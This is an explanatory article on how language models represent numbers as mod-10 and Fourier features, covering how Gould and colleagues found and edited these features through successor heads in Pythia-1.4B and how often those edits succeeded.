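# Mod-10 features: how language models represent numbers, and whether adding and subtracting those features changes what they output

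## How a number can be stored as directions and circles

A mod-10 feature is a direction in a language model's internal activations that marks the last digit of a number. One such direction is present when the model reads "2", "32" or "172", and another when it reads "7" or "47". Words with a fixed place in a sequence have these features too, so the feature for 2 is also present in "second" and "February". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described ten of these features in Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and edited them by subtracting one and adding another to see whether the model's output would change to match. Other researchers have since found numbers, months and weekdays laid out on circles inside other models, and have edited those as well. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained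 neural network performs. Numbers are convenient to study because the right answer is clear and it is easy to check whether an edit aimed at 7 produced a 7.

### From text to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, Meta's open model family of 2024, has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so "172" is a single token, and nothing in the token itself indicates that the number ends in 2. Mistral 7B has one token per digit. Levy and Geva (2024) studied the two models side by side because of this difference in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*.

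The way tokenizers split numbers has changed over the years. GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for some three-digit strings but not others. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), PaLM and the first two Llama generations moved to single digits, while a later OpenAI tokenizer split every number into chunks of three digits from the left, so that 1234 becomes 123 and 4. Among newer families, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen still uses single digits, while OpenAI's open models and the newer Llamas have a token for every number of up to three digits. In the token counts from *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), 100 takes one more token than 99 in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but the same number in Llama-3. For digit features, this means that Llama 3 has to fit all three digits of 172 into one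 vector, whereas Mistral receives the 2 as a separate token and has to collect the 1 and the 7 from earlier positions.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) provides useful terms for describing what happens to a token next, and Gould and colleagues adopted its notation. An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, each moving information by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at another. Where a head reads is determined separately from what it writes, which is a fixed linear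 map of what it read. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It passes the vector through many simple nonlinear units, called neurons, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a vector to it or subtract one, and the later layers will work with the altered total. Researchers call this steering. Elhage and colleagues note that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to look for "ends in 2" in a single coordinate of the vector, since it may lie along any direction and be spread over every coordinate.

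Gould and colleagues call such a direction a feature when a person can interpret it. This usage is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks into two claims: a model combines concepts by adding their vectors, and the length of a vector gives the intensity of its concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, under which a feature is any function that assigns a short list of numbers to the inputs on which it is active. A feature is a direction if the list has one number and lies in a plane, where it can form a circle, if the list has two.

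### Ten directions, or a few circles

Suppose a model has to store the last digit of a number n. It could reserve ten directions, f0 to f9, and add f2 to the residual stream whenever n ends in 2. This is called a one-hot code because exactly one of the ten directions is active at a time.

Or it could use a single plane and turn by 36° for each unit:

circle(n) = ( cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10) )

If each increase of 1 moves a point 36° around a circle, zero is at (1, 0), one is at (0.81, 0.59), and five is on the opposite side at (−1, 0). The angle for 32 is 1,152°, which is three full circles plus 72°, so 32 is at the same point as 2. Replacing the period of 10 with another period T gives a point that repeats every T numbers. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions that represent n as the cosine and sine of 2πn/T.

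The two schemes look unrelated, but a short identity connects them. Write d = n − r, and let [n ends in r] stand for 1 when n ends in the digit r and 0 when it does not. Then

[n ends in r] = (1/10) × ( 1 + 2cos(36°d) + 2cos(72°d) + 2cos(108°d) + 2cos(144°d) + cos(180°d) )

The five cosines repeat every 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2 numbers. When d is 0, every cosine equals 1 and the bracket adds up to 10, so the right side is 1. When d is 1, the cosines are 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1. The first four cancel and the last cancels the leading 1, so the result is 0. The identity holds for every whole number d because the bracket adds up the horizontal coordinates of ten points on a circle, whose angles are the multiples of 36° from 0° to 324°, each multiplied by d. If d is a multiple of 10, all the points are at (1, 0); otherwise they are balanced around the centre and sum to zero. The points that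 start at 36° and 324° share a cosine, as do three other pairs, so the formula counts each of these four cosines twice. The points that start at 0° and 180° have no partner, so their terms are counted once.

Each cosine of n − r splits into cos(n) and sin(n) terms whose weights depend only on r. Any representation that adds a direction for the last digit can therefore be written as a constant plus Fourier features with these five periods, and vice versa. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding statement for the embeddings of actual models in *Convergent Evolution*. They average the embeddings of all numbers that share a last digit, and show that the ten averages are related to the Fourier components at these periods by a single Fourier transform. The dimensions also match. Four of the periods give circles, which take two dimensions each, and period 2 takes only one because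 its sine is zero at every whole number. The total is nine, the most that ten averages can span after their common mean is subtracted.

The identity does not fix the strength of each period, which determines how the ten directions are arranged. If f0 to f9 have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the four circles all have a radius of about 0.45, and the period-2 part swings between plus and minus 0.32. If only the period-10 circle is present, the ten directions lie in one plane, with neighbours 36° apart and f0 and f5 pointing in opposite directions. Real models can fall anywhere between these cases. Fu and colleagues see clear peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examine. Keeping only those three periods in the identity gives a blurred indicator, with 0.6 for the right digit, 0.22 for the digits on either side of it, and 0.1 or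 less for the rest. The right digit still scores highest, but the smaller margin tolerates less noise.

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never present together, like a separate direction for each breed of dog. Ten perpendicular digit directions are reducible in the second way, since a number has only one last digit. A circle is not reducible in either way, because its cosine determines its sine up to a sign, so the two coordinates are not independent, and at most points both are non-zero. Engels and colleagues still regard a circle as linear in the sense that it lies inside a small linear subspace, and in their title they deny only that one dimension is enough.

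### Adding two on a line and on a circle

The idea of editing features by arithmetic comes from word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Gould and colleagues reasoned that subtracting k times the feature f5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding k times the feature f7 should give a vector that behaves like the one for "seventh", where k is a scaling factor.

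The word example works because the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen". On a straight number line, equal steps are exactly the same vector. If a model stores n as n times some vector v, then going from 5 to 7 and going from 1 to 3 both mean adding 2v, and the same "+2" vector works for every number.

On a circle no such vector exists. With the coordinates given by circle(n), the relevant points are

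1 at (0.81, 0.59) and 3 at (−0.31, 0.95);

5 at (−1, 0) and 7 at (−0.31, −0.95).

The step from 1 to 3 is (−1.12, 0.36), and the step from 5 to 7 is (0.69, −0.95). Both have length 1.18, but they point 144° apart. Adding the step from 5 to 7 to the point for 1 gives (1.50, −0.36), which is outside the circle. Its angle is 346°, or 9.6 in digits, so the nearest digit is 0 instead of the intended 3.

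On the circle, adding 2 is a rotation by 72°. It takes 1 to 3, 5 to 7, and 9 to 1, which is the correct last digit of 11. On the number line, adding 2 to 9 would give 11 itself. The circle gives the right last digit but loses the carry, so some other part of the model has to keep track of the tens.

If several periods are present, each plane needs a turn of its own.

| Period | Turn for +1 | Turn for +2 | Dimensions |
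|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36° | 72° | 2 |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 2 |
| 10/3 | 108° | 216° | 2 |
| 5/2 | 144° | 288° | 2 |
| 2 | 180° | 360° (no change) | 1 |

The period-2 part records only whether n is odd or even, and adding 2 leaves that alone.

A single "+2" vector also fails if each digit has its own direction. If f0 to f9 are perpendicular, then f7 − f5 and f3 − f1 are perpendicular too, and adding f7 − f5 to a representation that contains f1 gives a mixture of some 1, some 7 and a negative amount of 5. Relabelling all ten directions at once (f0 to f2, f1 to f3 and so on) does work for every digit, and in the Fourier planes this relabelling is the set of rotations in the table. The edit that Gould and colleagues proposed depends on knowing the starting digit, because it removes that digit's feature and adds another's. If this edit worked, it would show that the directions carry the last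 digit, but not whether the model has a general operation for adding two.

### Reading activations and changing them

To find such structure in a trained model, researchers most often start with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity off another model's activations. To train a linear probe for the last digit, they collect activations for many numbers, label each with its digit, and fit ten rows of weights, one per digit. The row with the highest score gives the predicted digit. A circular probe has only two rows. Levy and Geva fit them so that the two outputs are as close as possible to the cosine and sine of 2πt/10 for a digit t, then take the angle of the output and divide by 36°. An output of (−0.35, 0.90) has an angle of 111°, which gives 3.1 and hence the digit 3. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compares a circular probe, a linear regression whose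 output is rounded to the nearest integer, a ten-way classifier, and a small network with 512 hidden units. Each probe relies on an assumption about how the digits are arranged. For example, linear regression assumes they lie in order along a line, and a circular probe of period 10 will not detect a circle of period 7.

Probes need labels, and so they find only what the experimenter already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It is a small two-layer network that rewrites an activation x as

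x ≈ D · ReLU(E · x)

Here the matrix E computes a score for each of many candidate directions, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and D adds up the directions, which are its columns, weighted by the remaining scores. Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction while penalising the number of non-zero scores, so each activation is approximated by a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary with more entries than x has coordinates. The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million directions for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

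A sparse autoencoder could describe every point of a circle with a couple of directions active together, but the penalty is lower when each stretch of the circle has its own direction. For this reason, Engels and colleagues expect a dictionary to contain many overlapping directions in the circle's plane, and they look for circles by clustering dictionary entries that point in similar directions. We would therefore expect ten directions, one per last digit, from either a one-hot code or a circle, so the angles between the directions are better evidence than their number for telling the two apart.

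Probes and autoencoders only read activations, so learning what an activation does requires changing it. Ablation removes a component, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, saves the activation vector at some layer and position, and then runs the model on a different prompt, replacing the activation there with the saved one. If the answer changes to the one the source prompt calls for, the activation at that layer and position carries the relevant information. Copying the whole vector is imprecise, however, because it transfers everything stored at that position, when the question might concern only the last digit.

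Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for swapping only part of a vector. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is needed, using a tiny network that computes "both inputs are true". The network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20°, so each of its two hidden units holds a mixture of them, and it answers "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1). Suppose we want to change the first input from 0 to 1. Patching only the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false", because the second unit also depends on the first input. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network answers "true".

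In a language model nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it. In the form that Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, apply to Llama 3.1, the swap is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o is the activation on the original prompt and h_c the activation on the counterfactual prompt that supplies the new value. R is a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length 1. Multiplying by Rᵀ reads off the k coordinates of a vector inside the chosen subspace, the difference between the two sets of coordinates is what has to change, and R writes that difference back. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was. The weights of the model stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts R until the swap makes the model give the answer that a simple causal model of the task predicts.

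The score is interchange intervention accuracy (interchange accuracy for short), the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output. For example, suppose the original prompt is "two months after April", the counterfactual is "six months after October", and R is the starting month. A correct swap replaces April with October and leaves the "two" unchanged, so the model should answer December.

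This kind of search can also score poorly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit addition, using a variant of DAS that also learns how large the subspace should be. In each of two model checkpoints, the learned subspace had just over 2,100 dimensions, about half of the vector. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact counterfactual answer 1.6% of the time in one checkpoint and 12.5% in the other. These results are hard to interpret because the model may not store the carry in a swappable form at that point, or the search may have missed it.

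Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. For example, a probe could read the last digit with perfect accuracy even if the model's later layers don't use the direction it relies on.

Interventions can also mislead, because they can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recounts a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues from 2024. Suppose a direction u varies with the concept but has no effect on later layers, while a perpendicular direction v strongly affects later layers but has the same value on every ordinary input. If two prompts differ by δ along u, they differ by δ/√2 along the diagonal (u + v)/√2. Patching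 that difference from one prompt into the other moves the activation by δ/2 along u and by δ/2 along v. The movement along v changes the answer, although v never changes in an ordinary run.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Makelov and colleagues warned, based on their counterexample, that patching subspaces found by DAS may produce such illusions, but Sharkey and colleagues note that Wu and others contest the finding. *Position* (2026), which audits the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists the assumption that activation patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits. The survey on sparse autoencoders adds that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the account of its role in the mechanism is wrong. An edit that reliably turns "fifth" into "seventh" therefore controls the output whichever route it takes, but showing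 that the model itself stores and uses the last digit that way also requires evidence from unedited runs.

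## How ten mod-10 features were found in Pythia-1.4B

The ten features came from a study of a single attention head. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, one head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", "second" into "third" and "7" into "8". Gould and colleagues call this a successor head, meaning an attention head that raises the score of the next item in whichever sequence the input comes from. To find out how one head could handle so many sequences, they examined the vectors it takes as input.

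### A head that adds one

The idea came from an earlier project on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Gould, Ho and colleagues gave it seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", one for each weekday, and the model completed all seven correctly. They then multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix, as if that output were the model's final vector, and checked which day scored highest. Only one of the 144 heads, in the tenth layer, ranked the correct next day above the other six on every prompt. A head in the eleventh layer mostly repeated the day in the prompt, giving it an average probability of 0.59.

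The incrementing head depended very little on the rest of the model. In normal runs, it put only about 21% of its attention on the day in the prompt and attended strongly to a marker at the start of the text. When the researchers forced all of its attention onto the day, the model's answers improved. They also removed each MLP layer in turn, and removing the first did by far the most damage.

These results suggested a much smaller circuit. The researchers passed the day's embedding through the first MLP, gave the result to the incrementing head and the repeating head with their attention fixed on the day, and unembedded the sum. This failed on two of the seven prompts. In one, the top answer was "Tuesday" without the space that should come before it, and in the other, the day in the prompt scored too high. Adding one more MLP, which lowers the score of the day in the prompt, corrected both.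 The findings also held for prompts about months and numbers.

*Successor Heads* keeps the core of this circuit and drops the prompt altogether. For a single token t, the path is

scores(t) = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀( W_E · t )

where W_E is the embedding matrix, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the fixed linear map that the head applies to whatever it reads, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The formula contains no attention pattern, because the calculation assumes that the head is reading this one token. It also leaves out every layer between the first MLP and the head. So for any head in the model, we can put in "Monday" and read off which tokens the head would promote if it attended to "Monday" and nothing else.

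The dataset has eight tasks: numerals, number words, ordinal words such as "first" and "second", days, abbreviated days, months, abbreviated months, and letters of the alphabet. A head's successor score is the share of the dataset's tokens for which the path ranks the successor highest. A head that only copies its input would score zero, because no token is its own successor.

Gould and colleagues found high-scoring successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large has no successor head, although other GPT-2 models do, so a model can evidently learn to continue sequences without relying mainly on one such head.

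Because the score is computed on an isolated path, a head could also score well and contribute nothing in ordinary use, either because it never attends to the relevant token or because its output is too small to matter. Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, checked for this when they repeated the measurement at the AI company Anthropic. They used an 18-layer model and a similar collection of sequences that included Roman numerals, and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

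Their best head ranked the successor above all other sequence tokens about 80% of the time, and the second-best did so about 60% of the time. They then ran the model on whole sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", replaced each head's output with its average, and measured how much the logit of the correct next item changed. The three heads with the highest successor scores ranked first, third and fifth on this test. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13, and may have supplied them with input.

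One of their checks, attribution patching, is a faster way of estimating each head's importance. It picked the same top head as the other methods but otherwise agreed poorly with them. I would put more weight on the averaging test because it measures the effect on the output directly. That test supports the claim that successor heads produce the next item in real sequences. However, those sequences were bare lists, and Ameisen and Batson left open whether the same heads also do this in a sentence such as "The next day, Tuesday".

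### Position and sequence

The best head's second choices give a clue to what it reads. In the Anthropic model, the top output for "1" was "2", and behind it came "two", "second" and "February", along with "3" and "4". The head was sure of the position and less sure of the list. This is what we would expect if a token's vector were the sum of two parts:

v(token) ≈ p(position) + s(sequence)

On this account, "February" is p(2) + s(months) and "second" is p(2) + s(ordinal words). The head would only have to turn p(2) into p(3) and pass the other part along, so the same operation would work for every list.

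Gould and colleagues tested this on the vectors that come out of the first MLP. They trained two linear projections, one to extract the position and one to extract the sequence, and required the two to sum to the identity, so that adding a token's two parts always gives back its original vector. The test is to mix parts from different tokens. For example, the position part of "third" plus the sequence part of "Monday" should give "Wednesday". If P is the position projection, the sequence projection must be I − P, and the mixture can be written as

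P·v(third) + (I − P)·v(Monday) = v(Monday) + P·( v(third) − v(Monday) )

The right-hand side has the same form as the swap in distributed alignment search.

On pairs of tokens held out from training, the mixtures decoded to the right token with an accuracy of 1.00. Decoding only requires the intended token to score higher than the others, so this result is possible even if the vectors are only approximately sums of a position part and a sequence part. They would have to be exact sums if every mixture exactly equaled the intended token's vector.

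A harder test is to pass the mixture through the successor head and check whether it outputs the right successor, "Thursday" in the example above. Accuracy on this test fell to 0.90. On Roman numerals, which are not among the eight tasks, it was 0.125. The projections may not have captured a Roman numeral's position accurately enough for the head to use, or the head may be poor at incrementing Roman numerals. Either way, the evidence for a shared code is good for the common lists but weak for Roman numerals.

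Ameisen and Batson found a similar split using a different method. For each head in their model, they made a table of how strongly every sequence token promotes every other. They then analyzed all the tables together using independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources. One recurring pattern promoted the next item partly regardless of which list it came from, so "1" promoted "2", "two" and "second". Another promoted the members of a category almost evenly, whatever the input's position. They describe the two patterns as consistent with separate codes for position and sequence. This evidence is indirect because it comes from what heads do with the vectors rather than from the vectors themselves.

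### What the autoencoder found

The split shows that the model encodes position, but not how. The position part could hold a separate direction for each number, a single direction that grows with the number, or something periodic. To find out, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with a 512-feature dictionary on the token vectors from the first MLP, and repeated the training 100 times. Repetition helps because training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries.

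Some of the features active on a token have nothing to do with incrementing. A feature for "this is a numeral", for example, would be active on every number. The researchers therefore used the successor head to decide which feature mattered. For the token "32", they removed the active features one at a time, passed what was left through the head, and recorded how far the score of "33" fell. The feature whose removal lowered the score the most was the most important feature for "32".

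When they did this for many numbers, the most important feature tended to repeat every ten. Numbers ending in 2 often shared one most important feature, numbers ending in 3 shared another, and so on. The most common choice for each last digit is its mod-10 feature, which gives ten features, f0 to f9. The autoencoder was trained without labels, and the head's task was only to produce the next item, so nothing in the training singled out last digits.

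A code for the last digit suits an attention head because the head applies one fixed linear map to its input. A single map can change all ten features to the next one, with f0 becoming f1, f1 becoming f2, and so on until f9 becomes f0. If every number had an unrelated vector, the head would need a separate entry for each number.

On average, though, only 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the most common feature for that digit. For the other 41.5%, a different feature mattered more to the head. The method may account for some of these exceptions. A dictionary with 512 entries has room to split "ends in 2" into several features, perhaps one for small numbers and one for large, and the test would then count numbers with the less common feature as exceptions. The test also records only the top feature for each token, so it treats a number whose last-digit feature came a close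 second the same as a number with no such feature.

Part of the gap may also be real, because the last digit is not enough to find a successor. The ten features can explain what "32", "second" and "February" have in common, but the head needs other information to follow 32 with 33 rather than 3 or 173. To go from 39 to 40, it also has to change the tens digit. A rule that turns f7 into f8 gives the wrong answer for Sunday, which is in position 7, because the next day is Monday, in position 1.

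The result also does not show whether the ten directions are independent or arranged around a few circles, because an autoencoder would probably find ten directions in either case.

### A probe and single neurons

An autoencoder can produce patterns that come more from its own training objective than from the language model, so Gould and colleagues used two other methods to look for the last digit.

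The first was a linear probe, trained on numerals to predict the last digit from the vector after the first MLP. The probe has ten rows of weights, one per digit. The mean cosine similarity between a digit's row and its autoencoder feature was 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two random directions in Pythia-1.4B's 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or -0.02, so the two methods had clearly found related directions.

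A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45°. Some difference is expected because the two methods estimate slightly different things. An autoencoder feature is a direction that the token's vector contains, while a row of the probe is a direction for detecting one digit and ignoring the other nine. These coincide only when the features are perpendicular. Suppose two features are 60° apart. The direction that detects the first and gives zero on the second is 30° away from the first, so the cosine is 0.87 even though both methods are exactly right. With ten overlapping features, the difference can be larger.

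The researchers then applied the probe to tasks it wasn't trained on. For example, the correct answer is 2 for "December", because it is the twelfth month, and 5 for "Friday". The probe got 94 of 102 tokens right (92%), while guessing would get about 10%. This is much better evidence than accuracy on the numerals, since a probe with 2,048 weights per digit can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred tokens. The main text lists the seven tasks other than numerals as the test set, but the appendix includes Roman numerals and omits letters.

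The 94 correct answers show that numerals and words share a code, but they are weaker evidence that the code repeats every ten. For all the days and the first nine months, the last digit of the position is the position itself, so success on these tokens would look the same if the code did not repeat. Only tokens past the ninth position, such as "November" and "December", can show that the code starts again after ten. The evidence for repetition therefore comes more from the numerals, where the autoencoder's features recur many times.

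Gould and colleagues also found individual neurons in Pythia-1.4B whose activation rises and falls with a period of 10 as the input number increases. Each of these neurons responds to numbers ending in a particular digit and much less to the numbers between them. This evidence is valuable because it involves no fitting. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so researchers need a method to pick out a direction in it, and that method might introduce the pattern. The model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so researchers can examine a neuron without choosing a direction, and a period of 10 in its activation comes from the model itself.

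### Other models and the published version

Gould and colleagues repeated the autoencoder experiment on Pythia-2.8B, which is twice the size, and on a GPT-2 model, and found mod-10 features in both. The GPT-2 result is more informative because the Pythia models share an architecture and training data and could easily share a quirk. In Anthropic's replication, Ameisen and Batson confirmed the successor heads and found signs of the split between position and sequence, but they did not test whether the position code repeats every ten.

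Gould and colleagues posted the full preprint on 14 December 2023, presented the work that month at a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling, and published the final version in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They make the same central claims in the abstracts of the preprint and the final version: successor heads occur in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, mod-10 features underlie how these heads increment, and vector arithmetic with those features can edit what a head does.

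In the main addition to the final abstract, Gould and colleagues state that successor heads are important for achieving a low loss on examples of succession in ordinary text, meaning that the heads help the model predict such text. This partly answers the worry that the heads work only on an isolated path. However, it doesn't show that the heads rely on f0 to f9 to find the next item, since a head could matter in ordinary text without using those features.

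## Adding and subtracting the mod-10 features: what changed and what did not

To test whether the successor head uses f0 to f9, Gould and colleagues took the vector that Pythia-1.4B's first MLP produces for a token such as "fifth", subtracted some of f5, added the same amount of f7, and applied the head to the result. If the head uses these features to determine a token's position in the sequence, "eighth" should score highest among the ordinal words.

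### How large the edit has to be

With x for the original vector and k for the size of the edit, the edited vector is

x′ = x − k·f5 + k·f7

The rest of the path consists of two fixed matrices, one for the head and one for the unembedding. If L stands for their product, the scores are

L·x′ = L·x + k·L·(f7 − f5)

The first term is what the head would have produced anyway. The second is proportional to k, so each token's score changes linearly with k.

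A small k fails because it shifts the scores in the right direction but not far enough to change which word scores highest. Suppose that for the unedited "fifth", the head gives "sixth" a score of 10 and "eighth" a score of 6, and that each unit of k lowers "sixth" by 1 and raises "eighth" by 1. The two scores are equal at k = 2, so "sixth" still scores higher at any smaller k.

A very large k fails for a different reason. The second term depends only on the original token's last digit, so it is the same for "fifth", "25", "35" and "May". Once it outweighs the first term, 25 and 35 get the same top answer, although the correct answers are 28 and 38. The edit works only when k is large enough to replace the last digit but small enough to preserve the rest. That range can be narrow, and for some tokens it may not exist.

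Gould and colleagues set k separately for each token, as the projection of its vector x onto the feature to be removed. If f5 has length 1, k is the dot product of x and f5. Subtracting k times f5 leaves a vector perpendicular to f5. They then add k times f7, so that the new digit has the same strength as the old one.

In the experiments on months, they doubled k to 2, so they added f7 at twice the strength f5 originally had. Subtracting twice the projection onto f5 reverses the vector's component in that direction without changing its size.

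One possible reason for the doubling is that a projection measures how much of a feature a vector contains only if the rest of the vector is perpendicular to that feature. For example, if a vector is 3·f5 plus a remainder whose projection on f5 is −1, the total projection is 2, so the standard edit removes only two of the three units of f5 and adds only two units of f7. Or the head may respond less strongly to these features in months than in numerals. In either case, the doubling is an extra setting that the projection rule doesn't predict, so the result for months is weaker evidence than it would have been with the same k as for numbers.

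### How often it worked

Gould and colleagues tried the edit on tokens from several sequences, using every target digit for each token. They counted the edit as successful when the top-scoring item was the successor of the target. It succeeded 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for months, counting only cases where the target digit was not below the source digit.

"Not below" includes cases where the target and the source are the same. In these cases, the edit subtracts and adds the same vector, so a success only shows that the head can increment the original token. Ten numbers give 55 pairs in which the target is not below the source, and the edit changes nothing in ten of them. Nine months and nine targets give 45 such pairs, nine of them unchanged. After rounding, the published rates fit 49 successes out of 55 for numbers and 24 out of 45 for months, but they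 also fit 40 out of 45 and 19 out of 36, where the totals exclude the unchanged pairs.

The difference is small for numbers. If the 49 successes include all ten unchanged pairs, 39 of the 45 real edits worked (87%). The difference is larger for months, where the same assumption gives 15 of 36 (42%). Both rates are lower bounds, because if any unchanged pairs failed, more of the real edits must have worked.

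| Tokens | Published rate | Lowest rate for real upward edits |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers 20 to 29 | 89% | 87% (39 of 45) |
| Months | 53% | 42% (15 of 36) |

Even 42% is a substantial effect. Without an edit, a head that increments correctly gives the successor of the source, so it scores zero on these pairs. Picking a month at random would succeed about one time in twelve. The upward edits to numbers are strong evidence that the head uses these directions. They worked more reliably than the feature-removal test might suggest, since a number's mod-10 feature was often not the most important one in that test. A feature can evidently control the last digit even when removing a different feature does more damage. The comparison is loose, however, because the edits cover a single decade and the removal test covers many numbers.

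Counting only upward edits makes the method look better than it is. There are 90 possible edits that change one number from 20 to 29 into another, and half of them lower the number. If the 39 successful upward edits were the only successes, the success rate over all 90 would be 43%.

### Why downward edits fail

Besides promoting the next item, the head tends to give higher scores to items that come after its input than to items that come before it, which Gould and colleagues call a greater-than bias. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, Ameisen and Batson found that the best successor head almost always suppressed earlier items in the same list. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* describes a head in GPT-2 that often responds to a number with the next number "or higher".

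The bias leads to an error that Gould and colleagues describe as a "+10" effect. When they edited 35 towards 33, the head should have produced 34, the successor of 33, but it favoured a number ten higher. They print the two numbers as 43 and 33, but a head that increments should give 44 and 34, so they seem to have printed the edited number rather than its successor.

The equation for the scores shows why this should happen. Suppose f3 and f5 carry only the last digit, so that exchanging them raises the score of every number ending in 4 by the same amount. The gap between the scores of 34 and 44 then stays as it was for the unedited 35. The head already scored 44 higher, because 44 is above 35 and 34 is below it, so the edit can bring both numbers to the top of the list but cannot put 34 ahead of 44.

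In a "+10" error, then, the edit changed the last digit as intended but left the part of the vector that indicates the number's size as it was for 35. This supports the view that the model stores last digit and size at least partly separately, and that the ten features represent only the last digit.

The same reasoning suggests that the bias helps upward edits. Editing 25 to 27 raises the scores of 8, 18, 28, 38 and every other number ending in 8. The head will pick out 28 if it already scores 28 above the rest for an input of 25. An edit from 25 to 29 should likewise give 30, because 30 is the first number after 25 that ends in 0. The head would get the tens digit right without carrying. This follows from the linear formula and an idealised set of features, and Gould and colleagues did not test it separately.

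If June is edited towards March, the answer should be April. Unlike with numbers, there is no alternative ten places higher, because the calendar has no fourteenth month. The edit therefore has to raise April's score enough to overcome the head's tendency to score it below the months after June. This bias cannot fully explain the month results, though, since about half of the upward edits also failed.

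The scoring also doesn't show how close the failures came. A pair counts as a success only if the right answer ranks first, so an edit that lifts "August" from seventh place to second counts the same as one that does nothing. In a separate experiment on the language model OLMo 1B, removing five attention heads that attend to the starting year in a task about later years lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but it shrank the average gap between the scores of valid and invalid years by 1.98, from about 5. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, concludes from cases like this that accuracy alone is a poor measure of what an intervention does. Scores for the target and source answers would show whether the failed month edits were near misses.

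### Days and letters

Adding or subtracting the mod-10 features hardly changes the head's output for days of the week or letters of the alphabet, even though the head can increment both.

The failure on days is more surprising, because the linear probe from the previous section, trained only on numerals, gave the right position for most words in a test set that included days. If the probe can read a 5 from "Friday", replacing that 5 with a 7 ought to have some effect. One explanation is that the probe found a direction that correlates with a day's position, but that the head uses other information instead to get from Friday to Saturday.

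A rule based on tens also fits weekdays poorly, since they repeat every seven, and a model trained on ordinary text would probably store them in a form that does the same. However, a poor choice of k could produce the same failure, since edits to months needed twice the standard value to work even half of the time.

There was less reason to expect success with letters. People seldom number the alphabet, and a model gains little from encoding that L, like "second" and "February", has a position ending in 2. The head could continue "A, B, C" with a letter-specific code, without using last digits.

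These failures limit how much of the head's behavior the ten features can explain. The features control the head well for numerals, moderately well for months and poorly for days and letters. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* adds a little evidence on months. It describes a head that produces the next ordinal for 31.25% of months, such as "third" for "February". This would be expected if months and ordinals shared a code for position and the code for the type of sequence was sometimes lost.

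### One path, not the whole model

All of these results concern the scores of the isolated path. Gould and colleagues did not test what the running model writes when the edited vector is inserted into it.

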